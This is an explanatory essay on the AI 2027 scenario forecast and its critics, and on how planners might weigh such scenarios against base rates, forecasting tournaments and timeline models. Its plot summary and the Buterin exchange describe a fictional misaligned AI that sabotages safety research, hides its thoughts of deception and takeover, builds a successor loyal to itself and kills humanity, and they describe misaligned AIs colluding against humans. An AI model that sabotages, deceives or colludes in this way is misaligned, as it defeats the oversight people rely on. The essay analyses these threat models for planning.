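# Scenario forecasts of AI such as AI 2027: their use in planning and how to weigh them against base rates

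## AI 2027 and the terms of the debate

*AI 2027*, published by five authors on 3 April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. It describes, mostly month by month, how AI might progress from the clumsy digital assistants of 2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by the end of 2027. A planner in a ministry or company who reads it has to decide how much it should change their plans.

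Most planners will want a response to AI 2027 that falls between taking its dates literally, which would mean dropping every project that delivers results after 2027, and dismissing it as science fiction, which would mean changing nothing. An official might find the theft of an AI model believable and the dates far too early, and still need to know whether to pay for better security this year. The scenario is still relevant as of December 2026, because its decisive year has not begun and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind it, has estimated that events are moving at about 70–90% of the predicted speed.

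### The authors and the story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and presents a best-guess scenario of what that would look like. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI before leaving and founding the AI Futures Project. His shorter 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", had a reputation for accuracy, which led people to take the new one seriously. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who covered computer chips and security.

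Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, joined the project to make the drafts readable. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a great deal to its success. Alexander takes no credit for the forecast itself. Some of the appeal of *AI 2027* therefore comes from good prose, which isn't evidence for or against the forecast.

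The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which represents whichever laboratory is ahead. In 2025, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would with human researchers alone. In mid-2026, the Chinese leadership responds by pooling the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent. By the end of that year, the stock market has risen 30% and junior programmers are struggling.

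Progress speeds up in 2027. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which writes software better than the best human. The company runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best programmers working at thirty times normal speed, but because of bottlenecks elsewhere, algorithmic progress is only four times faster. Each better model speeds up the research that produces the next. By September, 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

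Agent-4 is also misaligned, with goals from training that differ from the ones its developers wrote down. OpenBrain's safety team has two main clues. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some safety research improves, which suggests that it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. This evidence isn't proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

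At this point AI 2027 splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. In 2030, when AI runs the economy and the armed forces, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company holds back for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, and with some luck humans stay in control.

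### How the authors wrote it

Work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, when Lifland wrote a first draft with some help from Kokotajlo. The authors started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, and did this many times, according to the PDF edition. They had no particular ending in mind. They wrote the race ending first because they found it the most plausible continuation, then added the slowdown branch to show how things might go better from roughly the same starting point.

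*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The exercise is a four-hour game in which 8 to 14 people play through the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can). It starts in April 2027 of the story, just after the theft and the arrival of the first superhuman programmer, because, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, this is the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The outcomes vary from there. Games differ in whether the AI follows human intentions, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in world war. Planners should take this variation seriously because the most frightening parts of *AI 2027* all come after April 2027.

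AI 2027 has five quantitative supplements, on computing power, timelines, "takeoff" (how fast AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence), the goals AI might acquire, and security. By Lifland's account to AXRP, the supplements influenced the story to different degrees. Dean did much of the work on the computing forecast early, and the team used its numbers directly in the story. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses and wrote in the likeliest. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the story by a year would have required a great deal of rewriting. The takeoff work influenced the spacing between milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly set out the authors' reasoning. The date in the title therefore began as Kokotajlo's judgment, which the later modelling partly supported.

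### What they claim for it

AI 2027 makes more modest claims than its title suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "one of many possible futures" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy", not a recommendation. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not endorse many of the choices people make in either the slowdown or the race ending. Before publication, the AI Futures Project warned on its site that any forecast so specific "will inevitably be inaccurate".

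Lifland says the authors aimed for accuracy in AI 2027 even though they expected it to be wrong. On large matters such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, they wrote down roughly what they thought most likely. They then added details they knew to be improbable, because a vague story contains nothing to check. He recalled giving the story's version of the AI's eventual goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

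The authors were also less confident about later parts of the scenario. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027, they thought progress from roughly matching a research engineer to surpassing all humans at everything could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. From October 2027, they were guessing at the strategies of machines more capable than people, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

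Always writing down the most likely next step can also make a scenario too calm, a problem Lifland raised on AXRP. If each month has a 3% chance of some wild event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens, so a story built month by month will contain none. Yet over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The most probable sequence of events, called the modal path, is in this case calmer than the future one should expect. Lifland thought that the team had probably included too few wild events, though he recognized that critics could easily have attacked any particular one.

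AI 2027 has a second ending partly because its authors worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried for a while to write a slowdown that would succeed even if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but could not find a version whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them.

### The most likely year and the median date

Much of the confusion about *AI 2027* comes from the year in its title. At publication, 2027 was the authors' mode for the arrival of AGI, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. The mode and median differ when a distribution is lopsided. Forecasts of inventions usually are, because something that does not yet exist can only arrive in the future, and may arrive decades later than expected. The figures below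 are invented to show the effect.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 83% |
| After 2035 or never | 17% | – |

No year in this table is more likely than 2027, but there is a 70% chance that the invention will not have arrived by the end of that year, and the cumulative probability passes 50% only during 2029. Two people can therefore share the same forecast even if one says "2027 is the most likely year" and the other says "probably not before 2029."

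*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. All of its models put 2027 among the most likely years. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. (An 80% range leaves a one-in-ten chance at either end.) FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the supplement, forecast a later date, 2033, and Schwarz explained why his group differed in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. All these forecasts assume no war, pandemic or other large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious break in supply chains. Allowing for those possibilities would move the dates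 later.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the project started, but it moved to 2028 shortly before publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that they kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the text as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had perhaps a one in five chance of moving faster.

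In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old most likely year with newer median-based figures. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was by then December 2030, about two and a half years later than his median at publication, 2028. Measuring from the middle of 2027 instead makes the shift look like about three and a half years, so his forecast had moved later by less than the headlines implied.

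It is acceptable to set a story in its most likely year, since it has to happen in some year. For planners, though, the right-hand column of the table is usually more useful. The value of a security programme that takes three years to build depends on the chance that the danger arrives within those three years, which the title of *AI 2027* doesn't indicate.

### The vocabulary

The dispute over scenarios like AI 2027 is older than AI, and a kitchen renovation can illustrate its terms.

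A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold, with causes and an order in time. A scenario forecast, such as *AI 2027*, is a single detailed scenario that its authors present as their best guess. For example, a family renovating its kitchen might predict that the cabinets will arrive on 3 May, the plumber will connect the sink a week later, and the family will cook dinner there on 1 June. A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event defined well enough to check later, such as a 60% chance that the sink works by 1 June. Scenario planning means testing plans against several scenarios, usually without giving them probabilities. The family might check whether its savings would cover a renovation that runs on time, and also one where the builder goes bankrupt halfway through.

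A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If a builder finished 14 of their last 20 kitchens late, the base rate of lateness is 70%. Those 20 kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. Someone has to choose that set, and another reasonable choice, such as all renovations of old houses in the town, might give a different rate. Estimating the finishing date from the plans, the pipes and the builder's promises is called taking the inside view, while estimating it from how the other 20 kitchens turned out is called taking the outside view. For *AI 2027*, the inside view involves arguments about chips and research speed, and the outside view involves asking how often forecasts of sudden technological upheaval have come true.

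Finally, the conjunction rule is that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. This is because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the second factor cannot exceed 1. If the cabinets have a 50% chance of arriving late, and the plumber has a 40% chance of cancelling if they do, the chance of both is 20%. The longer story may sound more convincing because it has more of a plot, but it is less probable. *AI 2027* contains a theft in February, a leak in October, a 6–4 vote and many other events, and the rule applies to all of them together.

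### Three answers to the planner

The AI Futures Project writes one concrete scenario in full, because working out the details raises questions that abstract discussion misses and gives opponents specific claims to dispute. A rival approach is to rely on probabilities and base rates. Its supporters argue that people can score numerical forecasts afterwards, and that every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true. A third approach is to plan across several scenarios and choose measures that work tolerably well in all of them, on the view that nobody can give reliable odds for something so new. CFG, a European think tank, has built a set of scenarios of advanced AI, and gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while doing so.

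## The case for one detailed scenario

Kokotajlo and his colleagues defend the practice of writing detailed scenarios, and most of their argument would still hold if 2027 turned out to be the wrong year. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that working events out in detail is valuable even when the resulting scenario is unlikely. The group therefore has to show that the detail gives planners something a vaguer forecast would not.

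### Writing out every step

Their main argument is about gaps in reasoning.

1. A plan or forecast stated in general terms can contain gaps and contradictions that neither its author nor its readers notice.
2. Someone who writes it out as a sequence of events has to say what happens at each step, and so runs into them.
3. People should therefore write out a plan for advanced AI as a sequence of events before relying on it.

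The best evidence in AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* comes from the group's own work after AI 2027. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder, the group noticed a gap that a list of recommendations saying "agree to a pause" would have hidden. A robust agreement would need ways for each country to check on the other, and much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop that technology, and changed which policies it wanted governments to pursue now.

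They call the general method scenario scrutiny. The supporter of a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the supporter asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that no actor could do better by acting differently, given what the others are doing. Being unable to write such a scenario is a warning sign, but writing one is only a minimum requirement, just as a client can require a blueprint from every builder without having to hire every builder who submits one.

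A liability law shows how the test works. Suppose that in the AI 2027 scenario, Congress passes a law in 2026 making AI developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm caused by their systems even if they were not careless. The law gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and it may stop OpenBrain from releasing a risky product or two. But it hardly affects the scenario's central decision, which is whether to shut down Agent-4. By September 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally to speed up research, so no customer has been harmed who could sue. If the company shuts Agent-4 down, it loses its lead over DeepCent. If it continues and Agent-4 is misaligned, there may be no courts left to award damages.

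Liability could still help. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which the courts survive, the company pays and the law helps. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and that a modest measure need not solve the whole problem. It asks supporters of such a measure to find a scenario in which the measure matters, then consider how much they had to change the most likely story to get there. In this example, people who disagree about the law would end up debating which danger is more likely.

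A story can also hide assumptions in its plot. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* complained of "necessary sleights of hand", and its best example is the revenue the scenario requires. In AI 2027, the leading companies use 80–87% of their computing power for research in 2027 and only the rest to serve customers. To pay for this, the leading company needs revenue of about $120 billion by the second quarter of that year, whereas OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion in 2029. A reader absorbed in spies and whistleblowers will probably miss this assumption, yet if the revenue falls short, research slows and the later dates move. A plot also conceals uncertainty. The story had to use a single figure for how long AI programmers would take to become cheap and fast enough, but the reviewer pointed out that Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to four years.

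The reviewer could find these assumptions because AI 2027 included its numbers in the supplements. This counts in its favour, but it also means that someone who reads only the story gets much less of the benefit. The writers gain most from writing out every step. Even they can become overconfident, as the AI Futures Project admits, because being specific about most of a story makes it easier to overlook the parts that still confuse them.

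Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog found another weakness in the proposal. One observed that every scenario makes unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule whom and who will comply without enforcement. Another doubted that asking about incentives makes sense when leaders act on ego or whim. The reply was that a plan loses marks if it needs a major actor to defy its incentives, but remains acceptable if its supporters can explain why the actor would do so.

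### A scenario of what should happen

The team applied the method to its own recommendations in AI 2040: Plan A, published on 9 July 2026. In their announcement, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction", but they think it is plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

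In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces the American president that nobody can control AI while the United States and China are racing. China has similar fears and is behind, so it accepts an offer of joint regulation that would enforce a tie. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the governments take control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. In *AI 2040*, companies also make all AI research public, which lets dozens of others catch up. The governments raise the permitted level of AI together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on misalignment.

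To write this out, the authors had to ask how long a slowdown could last, which the slogan "slow down AI" leaves open. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and the 1.5% of chips still hidden could, by their estimate, produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. They therefore want to use the pause within a decade or two. They also had to plan for the deal's failure. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a resumed race would be even faster than before. To address this, they propose an arrangement to destroy new data centres if the deal breaks down.

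Plan A reads like AI 2027 but was written differently. AI 2027 tries to predict the most likely development at each step. Plan A assumes that the American government chooses well, "by narrative fiat" as Astral Codex Ten puts it, and then predicts how everyone else would respond, including by cheating. Washington could ignore Plan A without refuting it, because the scenario recommends the government's choices rather than predicting them. Plan A would be bad advice if China would refuse even a good offer, if inspectors could find only 60% of the chips, or if some other plan would work better.

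The same difference affects how planners should read the probabilities. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a long podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Such low odds would be a serious weakness in a forecast, but Plan A is a recommendation, so they mainly reflect how hard the politics are. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen. More important, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. That risk is acceptable only if the alternatives are worse, as he believes they are.

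A recommendation still contains forecasts, such as China's acceptance of the deal and the share of chips that inspectors can find. Its plot can also hide assumptions. Commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader, Tóth Csaba, noted that they had considered many possibilities but not an American government takeover of the AI companies, which existing law might permit and many voters might welcome.

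Alexander suggests using Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask where the proposal is supposed to lead and whether the result is at least as good as Plan A. This seems a fair use, provided that critics can also win the argument by showing that Plan A would not achieve its intended outcome.

### Claims that people can check

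The AI Futures Project also argues that forecasters should commit to specific claims so that they can be held accountable. Vague forecasts are often compatible with any outcome, so nobody can learn much from them. By "sticking our necks out" and encouraging opponents to state their disagreements publicly, the project hoped to make it possible to judge years later who was right.

The group offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also invited sceptics to bet. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with a named judge to decide. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

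However, only some of a scenario's claims can be checked, and often not the most important ones. Anyone can look up whether the stock market rose 30% in 2026, but a theft of model weights might stay secret for years. The hidden goals of a system like Agent-4 are even harder to check, since in the race ending people discover them only when it is too late to respond. A scenario could therefore do well on everything observable in 2026 and still be a poor guide to 2030.

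Basch's bet also needs only a definition and a date, so it would work equally well without the story. Accountability is therefore a reason to make precise claims, but not in itself a reason to connect them in a narrative. The narrative adds an account of causes and their order. If programming were automated on time but AI research hardly sped up, for example, a planner would learn that the scenario was wrong about the mechanism, even though it got one date right.

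### Buterin's objection

A shared scenario can also make arguments more productive. People who disagree about whether "AI will be dangerous" may have different events in mind. If they have read the same scenario, each can point to the step they reject, and others can test that step. According to Astral Codex Ten, one hope for AI 2027 was that it would at least "get people talking specifics".

The exchange with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is a good test. Most critics had attacked the scenario's speed. Buterin also expects slower progress, but in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he set that aside and questioned how the scenario has everyone die. He argued that in the race ending, the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029,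 so it is unclear why people with that technology would still be helpless against a biological weapon in 2030.

Buterin listed defences that already exist or are in development. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by three and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 brings that number down to one or less, at which point an outbreak stops growing. These factors are rough guesses, and a designed weapon could be worse than measles. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

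He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers with good AI could find the bugs in their software before releasing it, and people could use AI loyal to them to resist manipulation by a stronger AI. All of these defenses require that the leading AI does not already control local security forces, everyone's computers and the flow of information.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied to Buterin point by point. He saw no contradiction, because he pictures the leading companies in 2028 merging with their rivals, partnering with them or driving them out of business. The wonderful inventions of 2029 therefore come almost entirely from AIs working for OpenBrain or DeepCent. These AIs are all misaligned and would quietly sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. He admitted that the race ending does not mention the mergers. He also conceded that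 a real conflict would probably be messier than the story's, that longer timelines would help the defenders, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right.

Other researchers then narrowed the dispute further. Abram Demski pointed out that Buterin's defences depend on AI that is not part of the leading coalition. Kokotajlo thought that even a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson countered that new physical technology takes years to spread, so a six-month gap might not matter much. He saw this as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project. Lukas Finnveden answered that several independent but misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans and divide the gains.

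The argument began with air filters and ended with the question of whether an independent developer will have a trustworthy AI close behind the first superintelligence. Governments can influence the answer through merger policy, rules on open models and decisions about whether to create a single national project. Buterin probably could not have provoked such a specific reply by criticising a general claim that superintelligence is dangerous. But the text left out the assumption that mattered most, which the lead author stated only in reply to a critic three months after publication.

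The exchange also shows how debate can focus on one plot. Buterin spent much of his effort on a biological attack, and Demski objected that a real superintelligence would probably find a better method than any the authors could imagine. If so, a successful defence against this one method is little evidence that humans would survive. Inference Magazine also complained that the story treats every nation except the United States and China as "background extras", which a planner in London or Delhi would have good reason to resent.

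Kokotajlo usually answers critics by inviting them to write their own scenario. He asked Buterin for about five pages on which defences people start building, where events depart from AI 2027, and how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle, because nobody in the story could build the loyal AI advisers until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining them. The challenge is reasonable for someone proposing a strategy but less so as a condition for criticism, since a person can spot a weak step in a story without knowing what will happen instead.

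People with opposed views can also clarify their differences without writing rival scenarios. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual economic change. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), they and some of the AI 2027 team set out where they agree and differ. One crux is whether progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, as AI 2027 predicts. Only one of the two groups had written a month-by-month scenario, so a shared scenario is useful for this purpose but not essential.

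### Preparing for what people can picture

The argument with the widest appeal is that people prepare better for events they can picture. Few officials can picture AI research running at fifty times its normal speed, so a story that helps them picture it should help them prepare. When Kokotajlo announced AI 2027, he hoped it would resemble reality closely enough to be useful in this way. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are worth running even though nobody knows how such a war would go. Even the sceptical reviewer at Inference Magazine credited AI 2027 with showing newcomers what very fast AI progress might be like.

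The comparison with war games is a reason to imagine events in detail, but not to rely on one version of them. An army would prepare badly if it rehearsed only one invasion of Taiwan, with one landing beach and one date. The AI 2027 team's tabletop exercises turn out differently each time, and its proposal for scenario scrutiny says that becoming too attached to one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing it. The team advises choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

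A frightening story could also help to bring about what it describes. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in the review, said AI 2027 makes scary outcomes "seem unavoidable" and hides the points at which people could act. An official who finishes AI 2027 convinced that China will steal the best model and race ahead may decide to race first. The slowdown ending and Plan A offer readers a more hopeful path, but neither shows planners how readers actually respond, and a memorable story may not help people make decisions.

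### When a decision cannot wait

One defence of AI 2027 is that people who ignore its model still have to make decisions, and usually rely on an unstated forecast of their own. This defence holds even if the scenario's numbers are poor. The blogger titotal found serious faults in the timelines model and warned people against basing life decisions on it, but an official who postpones AI security until the evidence improves is still betting that the danger will not arrive first. Better models take time to build, and if AI is advancing quickly, the opportunity to act may pass before they are ready.

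Being wrong in one direction may also be more expensive than being wrong in the other. Suppose a security programme costs €10 million and would prevent a loss of €200 million if powerful AI arrived within five years. Even without other benefits, the programme is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 10/200, or 5%. A planner who can't tell whether the chance is 15% or 40% should buy it in either case, so a flawed model is good enough for this decision if it makes 15% believable. If the programme cost €60 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the planner would need to know whether the chance was above or below it.

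This defence works best for cheap measures and reversible choices. A computer science student who leaves university for a job in AI safety can usually go back. In government, the best plan for AI arriving in three years may differ greatly from the best plan for thirty, and a compromise may serve neither case well. Rough evidence about timing is then especially valuable, but mistakes are also damaging, because officials who raise a false alarm may be ignored the next time.

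The defence is also a weak argument for a detailed story. The security programme depends on a reasonable chance that powerful AI will arrive soon, so a single well-supported probability would justify it as well as a scenario that includes a theft in February and a 6–4 vote in October.

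## The case for probabilities and base rates

People who prefer probabilities think planners should break *AI 2027* into separate questions. An official deciding on security spending could ask how likely spies are to steal a leading model's weights by the end of 2028, and ignore the scenario's 6–4 vote. To answer, forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case.

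Probabilities are clearer in numbers than in words. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it more hopefully. Similarly, readers of *AI 2027* can't tell from the story whether its authors thought the February theft was 20% or 80% likely.

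### How a forecasting tournament works

A forecasting tournament needs questions precise enough that nobody can dispute the answers. "Will Syria become unstable?" is too vague, but "Will Bashar al-Assad be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2016?" is specific enough. Forecasters give each outcome a probability and can revise it as news arrives. Once the answer is known, the organisers score the forecasts.

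The usual measure is the Brier score. It adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result, counting the outcome that happened as 1 and the other as 0. Suppose a forecaster gave Assad a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of being ousted. He stayed, so the score is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

If he had fallen, it would have been 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Lower scores are better. Zero means certain and right, 2 means certain and wrong, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. (Mellers and colleagues print 0.16 and 0.36 for this example, the results of a common variant that counts only one of the two terms.)

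Because the score squares the gaps between forecasts and outcomes, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a score of 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], where lower is better, and this is lowest when q equals p. Someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.48 if they report 60%, and 0.66 if they report 90% to sound decisive.

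One score is weak evidence of skill, because a bad forecaster can get the Assad question right by luck. Over hundreds of questions, luck matters much less, and the organisers can also check calibration, for example whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Organisers can then combine many people's forecasts into one. Suppose three people say 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4 to 1, and the geometric mean of these is 2.41 to 1, or about 71%. The Good Judgment Project, the most successful team in the largest such tournament, often moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. Squaring the odds here would raise it to about 85%. This makes sense if each person knows something the others don't, because someone who knew all of it would be more confident than any of them. If all three have read the same newspaper article, the adjustment makes the group overconfident.

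### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, ran this tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to find the best ways to collect and combine forecasts. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. Most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead. IARPA chose events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely, because researchers learn little from questions that everyone gets right.

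Kokotajlo, later the lead author on *AI 2027*, summarized the results in detail in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). He reports that the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, apparently meaning that its Brier scores were lower by those percentages. The team also did 25–30% better than a prediction market (where people bet on events) open to intelligence analysts with classified information.

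Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. The best individual in the second year scored 0.14. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.13 by always saying 93% and 0.32 by always saying 80%.

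The case for base rates in particular draws on an older and smaller tournament, which Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003. Experts of various kinds made predictions, and simply extending existing trends beat all of them. Kokotajlo concluded in 2019 that forecasters should use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". He called it "unpromising" to rely only on imagining a detailed scenario, adjusting it until it seems plausible and then judging its probability by how plausible it feels. He later wrote *AI 2027*, though with trend data and models alongside the story.

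### An hour of training

In its first year, the project also tested whether training helps by randomly assigning volunteers to receive training or not. It offered two kinds. Probabilistic training covered base rates, statistical models, common biases and how to average several estimates. Scenario training taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and consider the best and worst cases before settling on a range.

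Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that both kinds of training improved Brier scores by around 10%, with less than an hour of training a year. Supporters of probabilities might have expected the first kind to do much better. The project later merged the two courses.

This result counts against the view that imagining scenarios only misleads people. But it doesn't show that the approach in *AI 2027* works, because people in the scenario course considered several outcomes and finished with a probability, rather than writing a month-by-month story and treating it as a best guess.

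When trained volunteers explained their forecasts, they could tag the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly correlated with success, which is some further evidence for base rates. But better forecasters may have been more inclined to look for comparisons.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

*AI 2027* gave probabilities in a timelines supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic. In June 2025, the physicist titotal examined the supplement and its code and concluded that the numbers were not much more trustworthy than the story.

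The simpler of its two models uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, the horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that it would double in roughly 4.5 months, guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculated when the trend would reach that length.

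titotal objected mainly to the shape of the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic gave over 40% weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into less than four years, so the time horizon becomes infinite within that time, however short it was at the start. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The model also assumed that AI would speed up its own development, which makes the date even earlier.

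The curve might be right despite being strange, but titotal found little argument for it. Lifland and Jurkovic also entered the 10% as a fixed number, although the date depends heavily on it. With 5%, the 45 months become 90, and with 15%, they become 30. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the starting horizon too, although METR's measurement of it had error bars.

There was too little past data to settle the question. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

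titotal's broader complaint was that the story and the model made each other look more credible than either deserved. Readers found a gripping story accompanied by graphs and code, and could easily assume that careful research had produced its dates. The best-known graph, which showed time horizons shooting upwards, didn't even come from the model. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve to illustrate the scenario.

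### The replies and the revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They admitted several mistakes but defended the accelerating curve, and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must eventually become steeper than exponential. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can handle a thousand-year project would need to learn little more to handle a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialist knowledge.

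These are decent reasons to expect the curve to bend at some point, but much weaker reasons to expect it to bend by 2027. Lifland estimated how much easier each successive doubling of task length gets, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks suggested about 7%, and comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. He settled on about 8% for the next version but said he was "still highly uncertain".

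The reply to titotal's nanosecond test was better. titotal had changed the starting horizon but not the doubling time. If doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve later.

The most consequential error was a bug in the model's estimate of how much AI would speed up research. The speedup factor rose from about 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder. At the halfway point the code gave a factor of 3.06, but Lifland had intended 1.87. Applied to earlier years, the code implied that AI tools had slowed researchers down. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date by nine months.

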